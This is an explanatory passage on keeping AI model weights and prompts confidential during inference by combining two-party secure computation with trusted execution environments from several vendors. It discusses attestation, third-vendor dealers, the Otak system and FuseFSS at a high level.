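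The fastest protocols assume that each side is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the instructions but may try to learn from what it receives. Protecting against a side that sends false messages makes a protocol slower. If both sides run approved programs inside TEEs, attestation gives each side evidence that the other is following the protocol, so the faster protocols are enough.

That assumption may fail once an attacker breaks one TEE. If the attacker can only read that TEE's memory, the other vendor's share still protects the model. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key, like those extracted in 2025, could run a different program and send false messages. The lower-overhead protocol does not guarantee secrecy in that case.

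A TEE can also act as a dealer that prepares the triples and keys, which the two sides would otherwise have to generate together using computationally intensive cryptography. The dealer never sees the weights or the prompt, but it knows the masks. An attacker who broke both the dealer and either side could subtract the masks from the exchanged values and recover everything. The dealer therefore needs a TEE from a third vendor. For a model shared between a Vera Rubin rack and a Helios rack, that could be an Intel CPU.

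Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020) went further in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* and divided the dealer. Their system, Otak, splits both the weights and the input between Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. At each cloud, TEEs from three vendors jointly prepare the keys for the non-linear steps, so breaking one vendor's TEEs does not reveal the keys. Inference cost 5.4 to 385 times less than with earlier two-party systems, but the tests used small networks for tasks such as image and speech recognition.

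Adding a dealer would not shorten the FuseFSS times, because FuseFSS already assumes one. The two sides could avoid most of the remaining rounds by sending their shares to a single TEE that reassembles the activations and computes softmax directly. An attacker who broke that TEE could read the activations and, given enough of them, work out weights, so the model's confidentiality would again depend on one vendor.
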